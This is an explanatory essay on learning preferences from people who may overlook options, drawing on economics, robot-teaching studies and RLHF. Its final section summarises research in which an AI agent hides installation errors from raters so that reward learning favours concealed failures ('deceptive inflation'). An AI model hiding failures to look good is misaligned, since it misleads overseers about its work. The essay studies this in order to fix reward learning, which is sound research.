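An observer that learns nothing from a choice can still be unsafe, because it acts on what it believed beforehand. Alice's trip for coffee is an example. Let $p$ be the prior probability that she prefers the bakery in the closed courtyard, and $u$ the probability that a person who prefers it has missed the openings. For simplicity, suppose that she always goes to her favorite of the places she thinks she can reach.

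If Alice prefers fast food, she goes to the fast-food place for certain. If she prefers the bakery, she goes to the fast-food place only if she has missed the openings, which has probability $u$. After one trip to the fast-food place, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prefers bakery}\mid\text{fast food})=\frac{pu}{pu+1-p}$$

An observer who starts out 90 percent sure that Alice prefers the bakery reaches very different conclusions depending on $u$:

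| Chance that she missed the openings | Probability that she prefers the bakery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 |

The trip multiplies the odds in favor of the bakery by $u$, so it is decisive at $u=0$ and provides no evidence at $u=1$. The more ignorance the observer assumes, the more evidence it discards and the closer its conclusion stays to its prior.

Suppose Alice knows about the openings and just likes fast food. With $u$ at 0.5, an observer who sees her choose it is still 82 percent sure that she would rather have gone to the bakery. This can happen even if $u$ and the observer's 90 percent prior are both right. Out of 100 people, 90 prefer the bakery, but 45 of those miss the openings and go to the fast-food place, along with the 10 who prefer it. The observer is right about 45 of these 55 people but wrong about all 10 who wanted fast food.

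More observations help only if Alice's awareness of the openings can change between trips. If it never changes, a bakery lover who misses them once will miss them every time. Four misses are then as probable as one, and the observer's probability that Alice is a bakery lover stays at 0.82. If she notices or misses the openings independently on each trip, a bakery lover has only a $0.5^4$ chance of missing them four times in a row, and the observer's probability falls to 0.36. In an intermediate case, she starts out unaware but has a 10 percent chance of discovering the openings after each trip.

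| Trips to the fast-food place | Lasting ignorance | 10% chance of discovery after each trip | Ignorance drawn afresh each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.38 | below 0.001 |

Using the wrong column can mislead the observer in either direction. If the observer expects only momentary lapses, someone who loves the bakery but has never noticed a way in looks like a confirmed fast-food lover after eight trips. An observer who expects lasting ignorance can never confirm that someone loves fast food by watching them eat it. Giving the two kinds of ignorance equal chances doesn't help much, because lasting ignorance still explains every trip, and the observer's estimate never falls below 0.69 however many trips it sees.

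The notched mazes suggest that lasting ignorance is the more plausible kind here. The observer would therefore learn much more from a single trip when both places are clearly within reach than from another twenty trips like those already seen.

### Choices that reveal what a person noticed

Economists have the same problem with shoppers. They usually infer that a shopper prefers the product they bought to the others that were available. But as the philosopher Daniel Hausman pointed out, any preference can explain any choice if there are no limits on what the shopper may have overlooked, because one can always claim that they missed everything they would have liked better.

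Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, found that one modest condition is enough to recover some preferences. Let $S$ be the set of available options and $\Gamma(S)$ the ones the person considers, which economists call the consideration set. The rule $\Gamma$ is an attention filter if

$$\Gamma(S\setminus\{x\})=\Gamma(S)\quad\text{whenever}\quad x\notin\Gamma(S)$$

The condition is that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change which options they do notice. It holds for someone who reads only the first page of search results, because deleting a result from the second page leaves the first page as it was. It also holds for someone who selects the best set of options to consider by weighing the effort of considering each one against its likely benefit, because removing an option they had no reason to look at gives them no reason to look at others.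 The condition can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing a few unnoticed packets may make the others easier to see.

Suppose there is a coffee cart as well as the bakery and the fast-food place, and an observer sees where Alice goes when different places are open. The last two columns give two explanations of her choices.

| Open | Alice goes to | What she notices if she likes the bakery best, then fast food, then the cart | What she notices if she likes fast food best, then the cart, then the bakery |
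|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Fast food | Fast food, cart | All three |
| Fast food, cart | Fast food | Both | Both |
| Cart, bakery | Cart | Cart | Both |
| Fast food, bakery | Bakery | Both | Bakery |

When the fast-food place, the bakery and the cart are all open, Alice goes to the fast-food place, but if the cart goes away, she switches to the bakery. The cart's absence could not have changed her choice if she hadn't noticed the cart. So she saw the cart and must prefer fast food to it.

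Alice's choices don't reveal what she thinks of the bakery. Perhaps she loves it, but the cart parks in front of the entrance and hides it. Or perhaps she likes it least and goes there only because she doesn't notice the fast-food place without the cart to draw her eye to that side of the street. Her choices fit both explanations equally well, though an observer already convinced that she loves the bakery will find the first one natural. Masatlioglu and colleagues count a preference as revealed only if it holds in every explanation that fits the choices.

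A different pattern can prove that Alice overlooked something. Suppose she goes to the bakery when the bakery, the fast-food place and the cart are all open, but when only the bakery and one of the others are open, she goes to the other one. Removing either the cart or the fast-food place from the full set changes her choice, so she must have noticed both and preferred the bakery to each. So when she passes up the bakery with only two places open, she must have missed it. Maybe she looks around for something else only when she can't decide between fast food and the cart. The observer infers her ignorance from her choices, without relying on any view about what she ought to like.

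This reasoning can even overturn a preference that looks obvious. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a customer who visits only the front aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. The supermarket sells cereal, rice, crackers and tea. It always puts cereal and rice in front if it has them, and the boxes of cereal and crackers are too big to share an aisle. With everything in stock, the customer buys rice. When the cereal runs out, crackers move to the front and the customer buys them. When the rice runs out too, tea moves to the front and the customer buys it.

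The customer stopped choosing rice when the cereal disappeared, so they prefer rice to cereal. They stopped choosing crackers when the rice disappeared, so they prefer crackers to rice. They therefore prefer crackers to cereal, although they never buy crackers while cereal is in stock. A criterion by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which avoids assumptions about how people choose, would instead rank cereal as better for this customer than crackers.

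The method yields no conclusions about a person whose choices are perfectly consistent. If Alice goes to the fast-food place whenever it is open and to the bakery only when the fast-food place is closed, removing an option she didn't choose never changes her choice. She may prefer fast food, or she may not think of the bakery unless her usual place is closed. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as eye tracking, or a stronger assumption. Assuming that people always consider at least two options would be enough to recover every preference, but it would also rule out the possibility that Alice overlooks the bakery.

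### Finding inattention in prices

In practice, shops and insurers rarely remove products one at a time to see what happens, but they do change their prices. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how to estimate which products people consider from how they respond to price changes.

Take people who already have an insurance plan and keep it unless something prompts them to shop around. Let $\mu$ be the probability that they look at the alternatives, which depends on the price $p_0$ of their current plan. If everyone compared all the plans, standard models of choice would imply a symmetry. Raising the price of the current plan by a dollar would push as many people toward plan $j$ as raising the price of plan $j$ would push toward the current plan. But a higher price for the current plan also wakes people up, and some of them then choose plan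 $j$. The difference between the two responses shows how many:

$$\frac{\partial\log\mu}{\partial p_0}=\frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0}-\frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right]$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_j$ are the shares of people who choose the current plan and plan $j$. Suppose plan $j$ has 10 percent of the customers. Raising the current plan's price by a dollar adds 0.3 percentage points to plan $j$'s share, but raising plan $j$'s price by a dollar adds only 0.1 points to the current plan's share. Dividing the difference of 0.2 points by 10 percent shows that the dollar increase in the current plan's price raised the number of people paying attention by 2 percent. To calculate the number itself from such changes, the researchers need a further assumption, such as that everyone would pay attention if their plan became expensive enough.

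They tested a related model, in which people notice each product separately, on 149 Yale students who made 7,450 choices among products from the university bookstore. The computer showed each student a random selection from ten products, with expensive ones more likely to appear. They then analyzed the choices as if they did not know which products had been on the screen.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of a dollar on a product's appeal |
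|---|---|
| Assumes that students saw all ten products | −0.054 |
| Estimates what they saw, by two methods | −0.157 and −0.196 |
| Uses what they really saw | −0.173 |

The first analysis made the same mistake as the observer of the peanut shopper. Students often bought expensive things because those were what was on the screen, but the standard model's estimates implied that they hardly minded high prices. The other method came close to the truth, partly because the researchers chose what appeared on the screen using the same kind of rule that the method assumes.

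Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied 79,286 people in Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance program for older people. Each had about 12 plans to choose from, and 94 percent kept the one they had. If everyone had considered every plan, getting used to a new one would have to be as bad as losing \$1,224 to explain why so few switched. But only about 15 percent of people looked beyond their current plan in a given year. Allowing for this inattention reduced the estimate to \$287, which suggests that most of the apparent attachment to current plans came from not considering the alternatives.

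The method can also mistake a preference for ignorance. It attributes every asymmetry of this kind to inattention, though the researchers acknowledge other possible causes. For example, people may resent a price rise in their own plan more than they welcome a price cut elsewhere. They would then react more strongly to their own plan's price even if they read about every plan, and the method would count their resentment as inattention. The model makes more predictions than are needed to estimate it, so researchers can test some of its assumptions, and it passed such a test in the bookstore experiment.

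An observer can also make both mistakes when learning from comparisons between two language model answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are nearly equal from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If 55 percent of people choose one answer, an observer using a noisy-rational model with $\beta=1$ infers that the answers differ by 0.2 points. But if the difference is so hard to spot that $\beta$ is really 0.1, the answers differ by 2 points. Xing proves that comparison data alone can't generally separate how much people value a difference from how well they see it.

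This can reverse a ranking even when most people pick the better answer in every comparison. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst, but A's advantages are subtle. A beats B and C in 52.5 percent of comparisons each, while B beats C in 62 percent because C has an obvious mistake. If each pair comes up equally often, the standard reward model ranks B first because B wins more often.

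The figures in this example don't fit a single scale of quality, which is a possible sign that people overlooked something. If A is slightly better than B and B is clearly better than C, A should beat C more easily than B does. Xing found inconsistencies of this kind, larger than chance would produce, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. These inconsistencies don't prove that voters overlooked things, because combining votes from people with different tastes can produce the same pattern.

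In all three lines of work, an observer can detect inattention only when it varies with something the observer can see, such as which options are available, their prices, or which two answers appear together. If people consider each plan with a fixed probability, their responses to prices stay symmetric. If raters pay equal attention to every comparison, their votes fit a single scale. And if Alice never notices the bakery, her choices are consistent. These methods are therefore worst at finding lasting blind spots, which are also the kind that can mask a prior belief.

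### Inventing a want or overriding one

If a machine mistakes ignorance for preference, it may also make bad choices in other situations. For example, if it concludes that the peanut shopper likes high prices, it might choose expensive packets of everything. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025), participants reacted much more to some attributes of an option than to others, although the experiment set how much each was worth to them. Estimates of their preferences based on their choices were substantially wrong.

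Treating preference as ignorance is different because it gives the observer a reason to act against what the person chose. Suppose a machine has to decide where to take Alice for coffee. Taking her to the fast-food place when she prefers the bakery loses $L_1$, and taking her to the bakery when she prefers fast food loses $L_2$. The machine minimizes the expected loss by choosing the bakery if

$$P(\text{prefers bakery})>\frac{L_2}{L_1+L_2}$$

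If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so a probability of 0.82 is enough for the machine to drive past the place she has been going to. If being overruled is five times as bad as missing out, the threshold is 0.83 and the machine follows her choice. A small change in the assumed chance of ignorance would reverse that decision.

There is a good case for setting the threshold high. A machine that wrongly copies Alice's choice leaves her about where she was, but one that wrongly overrides it makes her worse off. It also may not learn from her complaint, because if it attributed her choice to not knowing how good the bakery is, it can explain the complaint the same way.

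Leaving people alone can also be expensive. In the Medicare data, the average person could have saved \$286 a year by moving to the cheapest plan. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl simulated a "smart default" policy that would automatically move people to the cheapest plan and let them opt out. If everyone were fully attentive, the policy would have no effect because they would all switch back. In the model with inattention, 96 percent of those moved stay in the new plan.

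Moving everyone who isn't already in the cheapest plan would bring an estimated average benefit of only \$46 per person, because for many people the savings don't make up for the trouble of getting used to a new plan. If the policy also made everyone pay attention, people would lose an average of \$25, even before counting the effort of paying attention. Moving only the 24 percent whose savings would outweigh the trouble of switching raises the average benefit to \$114 per person, or \$479 for each person moved.

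These benefits depend on a judgment about which preferences should count. In the model, people comparing plans cared a lot about premiums and hardly at all about what they would later pay at the pharmacy. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl treat this as an error and value a dollar of either cost equally. That is reasonable for money, but it goes further than correcting for plans that people didn't notice. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention the objection that what people choose to ignore may itself reflect what they want.

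The right to opt out protects people less than it seems to. In the simulation, only about 0.1 percent of the people who are moved go back to their old plan, but if most people aren't paying attention, staying is weak evidence that they approve. Someone who picked a plan carefully years ago and hasn't thought about it since would be as unlikely to notice the change as someone who never chose.

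## Asking whether a person did not notice or did not care

If Alice has never noticed a door into the courtyard, watching her buy coffee for another year won't reveal that she missed it. But an observer who can talk to her can point out the door and see what she does next.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* applies this idea to a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. Over several demonstrations, the person always keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not mind how close the coffee gets to the laptop, or they may mind a lot but have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

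### Attention multiplied by importance

The usual noisy-rational model has a single $\beta$ for everything a person does. Here each feature of the task has its own. A feature $\phi_i(\zeta)$ is a measurement of the movement $\zeta$, such as its distance from the laptop added up over the whole path. The reward weight $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they give it. The probability of a movement is

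$$P(\zeta\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{\exp\{\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\,\phi_i(\zeta)\}}{\sum_{\zeta'}\exp\{\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\,\phi_i(\zeta')\}}$$

The attention weight and the reward weight appear only as the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, in both the numerator and the denominator. Demonstrations can therefore reveal only this product, not the individual weights, no matter how many are collected.

Suppose a person can pass close to the laptop or take a wider path, and the two paths differ only by one unit of distance. The table gives invented weights for two people, before and after the robot draws their attention to the laptop.

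| Person | Reward weight | Attention before | Wide path before | Attention after | Wide path after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares but is distracted | 4 | 0.1 | 60% | 1 | 98% |
| Attends but hardly cares | 0.4 | 1 | 60% | 1 | 60% |

Before the robot mentions the laptop, both products are 0.4 and the two people behave identically. An observer can sometimes tell a driver who overlooked ice from one who likes it, because only the driver who likes ice will go out of their way to reach it. No similar behavior distinguishes a person who forgot the laptop from one who does not care about it.

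Economists face the same problem when they ask people to choose between products or jobs with several attributes. A common method sorts people into two classes, one that gives an attribute zero weight and one whose weight is estimated from the data, and treats the size of the zero class as the share of people who ignored the attribute. Hess, Stathopoulos, Campbell and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that this is misguided because ordinary differences in taste can produce the same split. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* likewise warns that the usual models exaggerate how many people ignore an attribute, because they can't separate those people from others who place a low value on it. The models therefore misattribute ignorance to some people who noticed the attribute but cared little about it.

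Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, prove that an observer can recover attention and preference separately from choices in which only one attribute is in play, provided the person always ranks one option above the other on every attribute. In one of their models, a shopper offered a single phone, described only by its screen size, buys it with a probability equal to their attention to screen size, and otherwise buys nothing. Choices between two phones then show which screen the shopper ranks higher. The ranking assumption excludes a shopper who doesn't care about screen size, so the theorem doesn't show how to distinguish that shopper from one who didn't notice it.

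### How the robot chooses its question

The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* starts by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature's values cluster when people pursue it consistently, so a wide spread suggests that they didn't pursue it, for whatever reason.

What counts as wide differs from feature to feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who pursued every possible combination of features and recorded the spreads. Let $U$ be a set of features that the person may not have pursued, and $\sigma_i^2$ the observed variance of feature $i$. The robot calculates

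$$P(U\mid\sigma^2)\;\propto\;P(U)\prod_i P(\sigma_i^2\mid i\in U\text{ or }i\notin U)$$

and picks the most probable set. With four features there are 16 sets to compare. If the observed spread of distances to the laptop is 20 times as probable for someone who ignores the laptop as for someone who pursues it, and both were equally likely beforehand, the laptop belongs in $U$ with probability 0.95.

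People also ignore things irrelevant to the task, such as an apple on the table. The researchers therefore used a language model to judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary, and dropped those judged unnecessary. This avoids many pointless questions, but a person with an unusual reason to protect the fork will never be asked about it.

The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle the remaining feature, the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It learns from both sets of demonstrations together, using the same reward weights for both but different attention weights. It assumes that the person paid low attention to the laptop and high attention to everything else in the first set, and the reverse in the second.

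The new demonstrations still reveal only the product of attention and importance. In the table, a robot that sees the wide path in 98 percent of demonstrations learns that this product is about 4. It can infer a reward weight of 4 only by assuming that attention is now 1. If the person is still distracted after the request, that assumption will lead the robot to conclude that they don't care.

### Simulated teachers and twelve real ones

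In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations from a teacher who ignored one or two features, then up to five more about the features it chose. It usually recovered the teacher's reward faster than robots that asked about random features. When the teacher ignored only one feature, the exception was height above the table. A teacher who attended to the other three features often kept the cup low anyway, so the robot had little left to learn.

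These teachers matched the method's assumptions about people exactly. They gave full attention to whatever the robot named. If it named only irrelevant features, they repeated what they had done before.

The researchers then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person worked under three conditions: the robot just asked for demonstrations, first carried out the movement it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The table shows how much the robot's score changed when it added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set. The score runs from 0 to 1 across the range of true rewards for a set of test movements.

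| Condition | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| Robot only asks for demonstrations | −0.018 |
| Person first watches the robot's movement | −0.016 |

The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions are statistically significant, but they are less than 4 percent of the scale. Most of the difference seems to come from the attention weights rather than from better teaching. When the researchers weighted all features equally, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as demonstrations in the other conditions. When they applied the attention weights in every condition, the three conditions no longer differed significantly. So naming a feature probably helped mainly by specifying for the robot what the demonstrations were about. This is still useful because people who watched the robot's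 movement often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

Participants also understood the request in two ways. Some took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance and brought the cup closer than before. Others kept it as far away as they could. Across participants, the standard deviation of the average distance measure rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with the explanation, while the overall average barely changed, from 0.378 to 0.380.

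The study can't show whether the method distinguishes people who didn't notice a feature from people who didn't care about it, because no participant had a reason not to care. The researchers told all participants the four aims, including keeping away from electronics and people, and repeated them before each condition. The named feature was also always the right one, and the initial demonstrations weren't the participants' own, so the robot never had to work out what a real person had overlooked. The researchers suggest that a future version could first ask whether a feature matters at all, which would come closer to making this distinction.

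### Asking for a comparison instead

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows the person two movements and asks which one they prefer, so they don't have to demonstrate again. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the pair whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulation, this method scored 13 percent higher than the standard one after five questions and 11 percent higher after ten.

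A second study, again with 12 people, separately varied whether the robot used these corrected starting beliefs and whether it named the neglected feature. Each change alone improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and the two together improved it most. This is better evidence than the first study gave that naming a feature helps. But participants again knew all four aims, the robot again named the right feature, and a simulated teacher had supplied the poor demonstrations.

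Telling people to look at one feature limits what the robot can learn from their answers. In simulations where the first teacher had neglected a single feature, the reward learned from these focused answers improved for a few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues explain that the answers don't show how to balance the named feature against the rest. Someone who cares slightly about the laptop and someone who cares a great deal will both choose more clearance if they look only at clearance. To tell them apart, the robot has to offer a choice in which extra clearance means a greater risk of spilling the coffee. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked doing the balancing themselves.

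### Situations that separate the explanations

An observer can also leave the person alone and change the situation. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, look for tasks in which people with different mental limits behave differently. They score a task $\xi$ by how much it should reduce the observer's uncertainty about a person's limits $\lambda$:

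$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=H(\lambda)-\mathbb E_{\zeta}\big[H(\lambda\mid\zeta,\xi)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and EIG is expected information gain. The observer can calculate EIG before collecting any data by simulating people with various limits and working out what their behavior would reveal.

The tasks were branching trees of hidden rewards. A player could click to reveal rewards, losing 1 point per click, and then chose a path from the root to the end of a branch. The simulated players looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered either the last two or the last five rewards they had uncovered. In a tree with two levels, all six kinds of player behaved alike, so the observer could do no better than chance, or 17 percent, at identifying a player's combination of planning depth and memory. In a tree with five levels, it gave the right combination an average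 probability of 78 percent. The five-level tree provided the most information about the combination, but a three-level tree often provided more per click.

Dubey and colleagues tested only simulated players, and the observer knew what every reward was worth to them. Their results therefore concern how to measure a limit when the person's wants are known. An observer can apply the same calculation to the coffee cup, where the wants are unknown. Rearranging the objects on the table doesn't help if attention stays the same, because the two people compared earlier have the same product and will behave alike wherever the laptop is. The observer needs a situation that changes the person's attention but not their wants.

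Putting a lid on the cup might do this, since the person no longer has to concentrate on keeping it upright. If the distracted person's attention to the laptop then rises from 0.1 to 1, they take the wide path 98 percent of the time, while the person who hardly cares still takes it 60 percent of the time. An observer who starts out undecided between the two learns nothing from one demonstration with an open cup, but learns an expected 0.19 bits out of a possible 1 from one with a lid. Five wide paths in a row with the lid on would raise the probability that the person cares to 92 percent.

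### What a person could have seen

Sometimes the observer can work out what a person knows from where they have been. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a robot that follows someone around a home and keeps two maps, one of where objects are and one of where the person thinks those objects are. The robot estimates which way the person is facing from their hips and shoulders. It then updates the second map with every object in the person's field of view that isn't behind a wall.

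The researchers tested it in a simulated house where most objects had moved while the owner was out. As the owner walked through the rooms, the robot's estimate of where they believed each object to be was off by 0.36 meters on average. A good part of this error came from limitations of the simulator, since a similar walk through an unchanged house gave errors of up to 0.25 meters. The robot could then warn the owner about misplaced objects they would need for a task such as cooking. The most cautious method tried picked objects that were relevant 77 percent of the time, but it missed 59 percent of the relevant ones.

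An observer could use such a record of what someone could see to estimate the chance that they were ignorant, instead of assuming it. If Alice has never been near the courtyard, her trips to the fast-food place are little evidence of whether she would like the bakery. The record can establish that someone didn't know about something, but not that they noticed what was in view. Kolb and colleagues assume that people take in everything in view, and the simulated owner did so by design. But the people in the maze experiments had every obstacle in front of them and still forgot many. The laptop, too, was on the table the whole time.

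### Whether the question creates the concern

All the methods that name a feature assume that naming it does not change what the person wants. But someone who had never thought about the laptop may start steering around it because the robot mentioned it. In the earlier example, if the question raises that person's reward weight from 0.4 to 4, they will take the wide path 98 percent of the time, just like the person who cared all along.

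Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they intend or expect to do something makes them slightly more likely to do it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was larger for socially desirable behavior and for easy behavior, and keeping coffee away from a laptop is both. The effect looks much smaller for health-related behavior, at 0.06 standard deviations for questionnaires in an updated meta-analysis, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*.

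A question may also help people form a preference they didn't have. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Everyone was unsure about at least one feature. Requests to see examples led to a stated preference 85 percent of the time, and requests for a technical explanation did so 75 percent of the time. The study didn't check whether these preferences lasted. Saracay and colleagues describe preferences as constructed in conversation, but in their formal model each shopper has a target item from the start, so the conversation can only uncover what the shopper already wants.

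It is easier to tell whether a person did not notice or did not care when the observer can take the person's goal for granted. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers who paid no attention to the size of the pods they planted. Access to trial data on pod size didn't change what the farmers did, but summaries that pointed out the relationship between size and yield did. It would be far-fetched to say that the summaries made the farmers want a better harvest, so the farmers probably hadn't noticed that size mattered. The observer can't take the goal for granted in the laptop example, because the observer is trying to infer what the person wants.

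An experiment could separate the two explanations by freeing people's attention without naming anything, and by naming something that shouldn't matter. Unlike in the robot studies, participants would have to choose their own aims.

| Person | Lid on the cup, nothing named | Robot names the laptop | Robot names the apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cared but was distracted | Keeps farther from the laptop | Keeps farther from the laptop | No change |
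| Didn't care, but goes along with the robot | No change | Keeps farther from the laptop | Keeps farther from the apple |
| Didn't care, and still doesn't | No change | No change | No change |

The lid is the more important part of this test. A robot's question about the laptop might create concern more easily than one about an apple, because laptops are expensive, so a person who ignores the apple hasn't proved that they already cared about the laptop. If they move away from the laptop without a hint once the lid frees their attention, they probably did already care about it. If they don't move away, the result is harder to interpret, because someone who has completely forgotten the laptop may not think of it even with a lid on the cup.

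Researchers could also fix what people want by paying half of them to keep away from the laptop, much as the Lunar Lander experiments used games with known goals. Any extra clearance among the unpaid half would then be an effect of the question. To measure how far people do what they think the experimenter hopes for, researchers could adapt a technique from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018), which deliberately manipulated participants' beliefs about the aim of a study. Across 11 standard tasks, the resulting bounds on this influence averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The influence might be larger in a study like the first robot one, where the researchers told people that their job was to demonstrate just what the robot didn't understand.

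Waiting to see whether the person later corrects the robot would be a poor substitute for these tests. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), 180 people asked a language model for help with everyday decisions such as renting an apartment. For half of them, the model first asked two questions about their preferences. Those people spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. A person who has just answered a robot's question about the laptop may therefore watch less closely how it handles the laptop, so their silence is weak evidence that the robot understood them.

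## Learning from raters who see only part of what an AI did

The main data for training language models on human feedback are comparisons, in which a person, usually called a rater, chooses between two options. The rater notices both options but can still be wrong about what one contains. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because it looked like a grasp.

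Raters judge what they imagine the AI did, and they can imagine it wrongly for two reasons. Part of the behavior may be hidden, as when a chatbot reads web pages that its user never sees. Raters may also leave visible behavior out of their construal, just as people in the maze experiments forgot obstacles in plain view. A developer can find out what was hidden by checking what the screen showed, but has to know something about the rater to find out what the rater overlooked.

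### Why hiding a failure can pay

Suppose an AI agent tries to install a program and fails. In one run, the log shows the error. In another, the agent uses a command that suppresses error messages, and the log is empty. A visible failure is worth −5 to the rater and a hidden one −6, because it is harder to fix. The rater sees only the log. If it is empty, they think there is an 80 percent chance that the agent never tried, which is worth 0, and a 20 percent chance that it hid a failure. The empty log is then worth

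$$0.8\times 0+0.2\times(-6)=-1.2$$

A noisy-rational rater with $\beta=1$ prefers the empty log to the visible error 98 percent of the time. A reward model fitted on the assumption that the rater saw everything therefore scores the failure hidden by the empty log 3.8 points above the visible one, when it should score 1 point below. Training on that reward teaches the agent to hide its errors.

An observer who knew the rater's beliefs could do better. If the observer also knew that doing nothing is worth 0 and a visible failure is worth −5, it could solve $0.2x=-1.2$ and get the correct value of −6.

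The example is a simplified version, with invented numbers, of one by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their general setting, $\vec s$ is everything that happened, $\vec o$ is what the rater saw, and $G(\vec s)$ is the return, the total reward for what happened. The rater has a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about what happened and makes a noisy-rational choice based on the expected return:

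$$\bar G(\vec o)=\sum_{\vec s}B(\vec s\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s)$$

If the same behavior always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)$, the value of $\bar G$ for what the rater sees when $\vec s$ happens. This trains the agent to maximize how good its behavior looks to the rater.

### Inflated results and costly proof

Lang and colleagues prove that there are only two ways for this to go wrong. The overestimation error of a piece of behavior is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Let $J$ be an agent's average true return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent return, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ its average overestimation and underestimation errors. Then

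$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

A policy that RLHF rates highest has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than a truly best policy, assuming that neither policy is best by both measures. Both sides of the equation are therefore larger for the RLHF policy, so its overestimation is higher, its underestimation is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call higher overestimation that makes a policy look better "deceptive inflation". They call lower underestimation that comes with a lower true return "overjustification".

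Hiding error messages is an example of deceptive inflation. The paper's example of overjustification is a hypothetical PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next, but spends all of it on the explanation. The advisor ends up better informed, but the student has wasted most of the meeting.

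The proof is almost routine, so it is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how large the damage will be. An agent can also count as deceptive without intending to mislead, for example by doing nothing when the rater takes silence for success.

Lang and colleagues tested two installation tasks with simulated raters. In the CUDA task, the agent can suppress error messages. In the NumPy task, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can turn on a long log that the rater would rather not see. In both, the agent can also skip the installation.

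| Task and chance of success | What the rater makes of silence | Standard RLHF | RLHF that knows the rater's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Tries to install | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of a success | Skips it | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of a success | Installs with the long log | Installs quietly (best) |

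Making raters more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. In the second row, the installation is so unlikely to succeed that the agent shouldn't try it, but a suspicious rater would take an empty log for a hidden failure. The agent tries anyway, because a visible failure looks better to that rater than an empty log.

### What comparisons leave open when the beliefs are known

Knowing the rater's beliefs didn't help in the first row because a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's comparisons therefore determine only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, a value of 5 for each fits the feedback, but so does a value of 105 for success with error messages suppressed and −95 for success without. An agent trained on the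 second pair of values would always suppress its error messages.

In general, the rater's choices determine the return function up to a constant and any element of

$$\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

The kernel $\ker B$ contains every change to the returns that leaves the rater's expectations the same, whatever the rater sees. The image $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains every change that some reward function could produce. If the two have only zero in common, as in the NumPy task, the comparisons are enough. Lang and colleagues found that the second row of the table has the same problem as the first, and attributed the good result there to luck. They also give a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behavior than standard RLHF.

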